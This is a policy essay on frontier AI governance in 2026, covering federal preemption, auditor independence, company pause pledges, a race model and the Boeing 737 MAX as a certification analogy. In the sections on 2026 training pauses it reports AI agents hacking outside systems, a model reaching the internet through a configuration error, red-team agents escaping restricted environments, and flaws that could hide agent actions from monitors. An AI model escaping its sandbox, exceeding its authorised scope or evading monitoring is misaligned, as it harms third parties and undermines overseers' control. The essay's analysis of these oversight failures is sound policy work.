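A federal law that preempts, or displaces, state AI laws could make dozens of state campaigns unnecessary for the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates from its own assumptions that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

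Industry groups have often failed to stop state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. These losses suggest that the industry doesn't control these institutions.

The Trump administration tried other methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces them:

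- In December 2025 Executive Order 14365 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it.

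The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president and the commission lack the power to override state laws by themselves. But the federal government can discourage states from regulating AI without winning in court. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled.

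In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader opposing it. The letter shows federal pressure, but Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require evidence that the industry was behind that pressure.

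### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would combine stronger safety rules with limits on the states. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would leave that decision to a judge.

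In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from creating new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for developers. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

An earlier discussion draft by the same two representatives would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. At one doubling every four months, three years allows nine doublings, or growth by a factor of about 500. A group of 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

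It would be hard to prove that the industry captured the FRONTIER Act. Even with Section 9(b), the federal government would gain the power to stop dangerous models, a power no state has given its own regulators, and audits would apply nationwide. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, but the public might too. The greater danger is that Congress could weaken the federal rules later, after the states had lost the power to replace them.

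To reduce that danger, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" on 19 November, under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers in January but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

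The main argument that House Democrat Sam Liccardo hears against safety rules is competition with China. If enough members of Congress accept this argument, the race that tempts developers to cut testing will also delay the law that would subject them to audits.

### Ball's competing private auditors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers a reason to accept oversight before Congress forces them to. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the scheme. Injured people could no longer sue a certified developer over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models.

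Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a general-purpose technology. He argues that we don't hold a telephone company responsible when a criminal uses its network for fraud, and AI will have even more uses. Courts normally ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, but almost any human activity is a foreseeable use of a system that can reason. Lawsuits are also wasteful, since only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

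The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because Ball's scheme is optional, while many of the industries with this protection are, as he acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in America. The scheme's effect would also depend heavily on how the law defined misuse. Ball is mainly concerned with customers who harm other people, and would leave developers liable if a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people. But OpenAI already blames Adam Raine's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and a loosely written law might let it use the certificate against his parents.

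Competition between the private bodies could also lower their standards. Suppose one body requires two extra months of testing and another requires none, and both certificates give the same legal protection. A developer racing its competitors would choose the second, and the stricter body would have to relax its rules or lose clients. Rasmussen described shipowners exerting similar influence over the classification societies that assessed their ships. Ball recognises this risk and relies on the government to oversee the bodies and withdraw authorisation from lax ones. That would bring back much of the problem he wanted to avoid, since officials would need to know enough about AI to recognise a poor audit.

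Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored SB 813. Early versions of the bill offered certified developers a defence against injury claims. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) examined a version without this defence, which technology trade associations still opposed. Without the defence, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but injured people keep their right to sue.

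### Who should choose the auditor?

Illinois doesn't have competing certifiers, but its developers will still choose and pay their own auditors. The law bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from making the fee depend on the result. An auditor who writes a harsh report may still expect the developer to hire someone else the next year. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to avoid this conflict of interest.

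The best evidence on the question comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one.

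The new system changed the auditors' incentives. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff revisited some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying.

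Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, compared with plants under the old one, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest audits had this effect probably because managers could no longer rely on false reports to hide their emissions from the regulator.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, because the researchers also changed the auditors' pay and added repeat checks. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A second inspector can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a company has properly assessed the risk of a cyberattack. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would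 measure.

Illinois could still copy much of the system. Its law already requires large developers to cover the cost of administering it, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It could choose them at random from a list like California's register and ask a second team to repeat part of each audit. The hardest part might be finding enough auditors who understand frontier models and don't hope to work for the few companies that build them.

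## Company pledges to pause under competition

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, so the effect of these audits will depend heavily on what the frameworks promise. In 2023, Anthropic made an unusually demanding pledge to stop rather than train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone might leave the world less safe. By the end of August 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless paused some of their training.

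### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The pledge dates from the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The last version to contain the pledge, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each required. One was the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wanted to make a biological or nuclear weapon. If a model had this ability and Anthropic couldn't protect it adequately, even with temporary measures, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the company's defences against theft were good enough.

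Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this reasoning the basis of the whole document. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

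| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, or use the footnote to require less | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a close race, where stopping costs the most and a promise to stop would matter most.

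Anthropic called pausing under competition a "collective action problem". It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models pass the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low. But a laboratory trial takes so long that stronger models are available before the trial ends. Second, the federal government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Third, the policy's later stages might need security against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

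Some supporters had seen the old policy as a binding commitment, and they had reason to feel let down. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It also took on new duties, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger anyway, its board and an outside trust must approve the report. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That was never in doubt, and the company did not say when it would pause.

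### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

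The conditions rule out a secret change, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. Keeping stronger safeguards than a rival also requires little if the rival has almost none.

Under the two policies, a single reckless release by a third developer could give both Anthropic and OpenAI grounds to lower their standards in the same month. Their safeguards could therefore weaken together, even though the companies have separate engineers, classifiers and security teams.

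### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such pressure might operate. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

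A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much it minds losing. The scale runs from *e* = 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to *e* = 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The level of safety that a team chooses in equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own choice, depends on what the teams know:

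- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, everyone chooses *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*.
- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

Safety can't exceed 1, so a team chooses 1 whenever its formula gives more. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

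| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually does too, although when enmity is very low a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions without losing the race.

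The race is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, since a team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make the race safer if the leader sees that it is far ahead, or more dangerous if it sees a rival close behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows the same logic. It commits the company to delay when it is far ahead, but not when a careless rival is close.

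### Two companies and one rule

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.9 and company B has 0.7. Both know this, and both have an enmity of 0.4, so each gets 0.6 if the other wins safely.

If both choose full safety, A wins and there is no disaster. But B can do better by cutting its safety to 0.79. Its score is then −0.09, just above A's −0.10, so B wins and has a 79% chance of getting 1. That beats a certain 0.6. A will expect this and cut its own safety, B will cut further, and so on until A's safety has fallen to

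0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

B could now win only by going below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.3. Letting A win also gives B 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so B stops. A wins, as it would have at the start, but now with a 50% chance of disaster.

Next, suppose a government requires full safety from both companies and can enforce it. B can no longer overtake A by being less safe, so A doesn't risk its lead by being careful. Even a weaker rule, requiring a safety level of at least 0.85, would work, because B would have to go below 0.8 to overtake a fully safe A. B is also better off under the rule than in a race.

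If B is in another country, the rule binds only A. B cuts its safety to 0.79 and wins.

| Situation | Winner | Chance of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Full safety required of both | A | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Full safety required of A only | B | 21% | 0.47 | 0.79 |

A now has a reason to lobby against the rule. If its government relaxed the rule, A could retake the lead by lowering its safety to 0.98, and the two would start undercutting each other again. A would end up with 0.50 instead of 0.47, while the chance of disaster would rise from 21% to 50%.

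In this example the one-sided rule is much safer than no rule, which seems to contradict Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. This happens because B cuts safety only as far as it must to win, and it doesn't have to cut much when A isn't racing. If B instead chose a safety level of 0.3 whatever A did, B would win against a fully safe A with a 70% chance of disaster. If A raced and won, the chance would be about 50%. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its rivals being careless by habit, not just to catch up. The policy offers no evidence about which kind they are.

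The model is very simple, with one race, one prize and no customers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because people won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That may be true of dangers to the buyer, but it is less reassuring about harm to outsiders, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The model also treats safety work only as a delay, although a developer may need some of it to make a product work at all.

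### What stopped training in 2026

Companies in a close race should not stop voluntarily, according to the model, but in 2026 two of them did so repeatedly.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Its agents' unauthorised actions online |
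| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher safety standards, with no incident |

OpenAI's August pause kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many other Astra workloads also had to wait for more secure environments. The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covered. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within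 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares this pause with OpenAI's. Because the two overlapped, each company was at less of a competitive disadvantage than if it had paused alone.

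On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The pause therefore led to repairs, some of which also helped other companies.

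It is less clear that 11 days was long enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This may have been more expensive than pausing training, which delays revenue, because cancelling the release of a finished product loses revenue immediately.

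Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against the race model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

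### The price and the motive

OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had carried a real competitive cost, as Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports, but gave no sum. The pace of progress provides a rough scale. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated, a rival that kept going would improve by

2^(11/122) − 1 ≈ 6%

during an 11-day pause, and by about 27% during one of six weeks. Both figures overstate the loss, because the pausing company continues some of its research. A leading developer could probably recover from either. A pause of a year would be a different matter, allowing three doublings, or an eightfold improvement.

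Most of the pauses followed a failure in the company's own systems. These incidents are the simplest explanation for the pauses, but they were also public, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced its pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. A company that had just admitted this would have looked reckless if it had carried on.

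Legal exposure may have contributed to the two companies' pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. But there is no public evidence that lawyers prompted either pause, and no regulator ordered one.

The November delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Amodei might have used the announcement to reassure customers and legislators, but it was unlikely to please investors. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

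Amodei's other announcement that day shows more clearly what competition still prevents. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors to release models quickly. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time.

### Amodei's proposal and the employees' letter

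Several companies might be able to pause for longer together than one could alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, then coordinate on the pace of development, and finally seek cooperation between countries. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* stresses, he wanted to slow development until safety work could catch up, not halt it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

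The first step is the most practical because an agreement to be careful is of little use if nobody can check compliance. In the worked example, B would gain most by secretly breaking the rule while A obeys it. Evaluators could detect this, but the race model suggests that they should be careful about what they pass on. Evidence that a rival has kept its safeguards makes restraint easier, while news that the rival is only weeks behind may make it harder.

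AI company employees have also called for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures don't bind their employers, but a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September. One of his reasons, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, was that the developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before 2030.

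By November Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures would not spread to every company, and in a second essay he asked Congress for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the most dangerous ones. Hours later OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Nobody can reliably measure how far AI exceeds human intelligence or how much safety methods have improved, so the proposal is further from being a usable rule than a waiting period measured in days.

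### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

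None of those three measures requires a company to slow down, though they could help indirectly if auditors exposed developers that were cutting back on testing. Another strength is that the signatories include Meta, whose chief executive had not endorsed Amodei's call. But a company that signed because the others did could also leave if the others did. Trump said that week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

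The accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers, the rivals outside US jurisdiction that most American arguments about AI focus on. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the plan, which called for the next exchange by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

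Talks between the US and China about AI incidents are a modest start. They could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, and might reduce enmity, which the race model treats as a major source of danger. But they don't limit what either country trains. A limit would require each country to verify what was happening in the other's data centres, at a time when the US is trying to keep Chinese companies from renting its chips.

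### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

US antitrust law is a further obstacle for American companies. Its main statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between rivals to restrict output, and an agreement to build AI more slowly looks very much like one, whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight find that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies' broader request to Congress and regulators, which would cover a coordinated slowdown.

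Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel.

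These critics have a point. Two companies that agreed not to release better models could charge more for the ones they had, and a start-up might be able to enter the market only on terms its largest competitors had written. An outsider would struggle to tell an anticompetitive agreement from a sincere safety agreement, since both lead to fewer releases.

Others think a waiver is unnecessary. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any worried developer to a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

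Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. This would cover a warning about a new jailbreak. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases, which is what a slowdown would involve. More general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies had not issued a replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

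The wording of an agreement could matter a lot. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether output falls. They could have agreed on shared safety tests and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

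A shared standard creates a risk that companies will agree not to exceed it. European carmakers worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that adopted a common 14-day wait would need to leave each other free to wait longer, even 90 days.

A statute would avoid most of this, because companies that pause on government orders have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to sign any agreement. But a company can lobby for a statute that suits it, so Ferguson's suspicion would then apply to the drafting of the law instead of the agreement.

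## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft makers have worked under a statute of this kind for decades. Every airliner design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a manufacturer can't overtake its rivals by skipping the review. The FAA nevertheless approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators have read Boeing's internal emails, contracts and test records, so there is much better evidence of how commercial pressure affected the engineering and the licence than there is for any of the AI cases.

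The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is harsh, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general and a panel of American and foreign regulators also examined the certification and support many of its main findings.

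### An old design with new engines

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which it said would use up to 15% less fuel than earlier models. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told staff he didn't expect to put new engines on the existing 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

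Keeping the old design also made approval easier. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, so Boeing only had to apply for an amendment to that certificate. The agency can excuse an amended design from some newer standards. It excused the MAX from having a modern alerting system after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. These systems help pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first, and the committee thinks one might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

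The new engines were larger and had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single false reading could set it off.

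### $1 million per aircraft

Airlines that already flew 737s wanted to avoid sending their pilots back to a simulator. Boeing therefore made it a design objective that the FAA would not require simulator training for the MAX. A contract signed in December 2011 required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

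At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to call it an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

This meeting is the clearest evidence in the case that a common cause weakened two safeguards. The aircraft's safety depended on pilots recognising what MCAS was doing if a sensor failed, and on the regulator examining MCAS closely in case Boeing's design was flawed. Describing the software as a minor addition made pilots less likely to recognise what it was doing and the regulator less likely to examine it closely, and Boeing had the same commercial reason for wanting both.

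Boeing had evidence in 2012 that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated by mistake. When this happened in a simulator that year, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

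In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surfaces further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the request. That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training without a simulator, which it estimated would take pilots about two hours.

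In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. The manufacturer pays employees called authorised representatives to check, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design meets the agency's rules. The auditors that AI developers will hire in Illinois will be more independent in one respect, because they will work for a different company.

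The committee documented four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. After a test flight in 2016, one representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which contributed to the crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and he didn't pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

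Investigators differ on how far this pressure affected the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found undue pressure on representatives who were certifying the MAX, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The inspector general also found undue pressure at Boeing during those years, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that none of the problems he identified related directly to the MAX.

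Boeing's secrecy was only part of the FAA's difficulty. The panel found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but officials in other offices did not.

A second report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The process didn't deal adequately with new technology in an old model, and the FAA fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS only after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the process might therefore have passed the MAX.

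### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty second-hand sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor set off MCAS, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The following day, 29 October, a new crew fought MCAS as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

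Boeing had also fitted a warning to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the crash.

Days after the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice on how to respond to a false reading, without naming MCAS. Boeing described the system to its customers on 10 November, after airlines asked about it.

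In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots in November that the rewrite might take about six weeks.

A rough calculation shows why officials might have thought they could wait. Suppose 3,600 aircraft, about the number Boeing had sold by 2017, each fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then mean one every 7,200 aircraft-years. If 300 MAXs were flying during the next three months, they would add up to 75 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes in that time would be

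75 ÷ 7,200 ≈ 0.01

or about a 1% chance of one crash. But the FAA's estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. MCAS had already misfired on two flights, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes over the three months would be about 0.5. Two flights can't establish the true rate, but they were a good reason to doubt the assumption. Boeing's simulator test was another, and the FAA had apparently never seen it.

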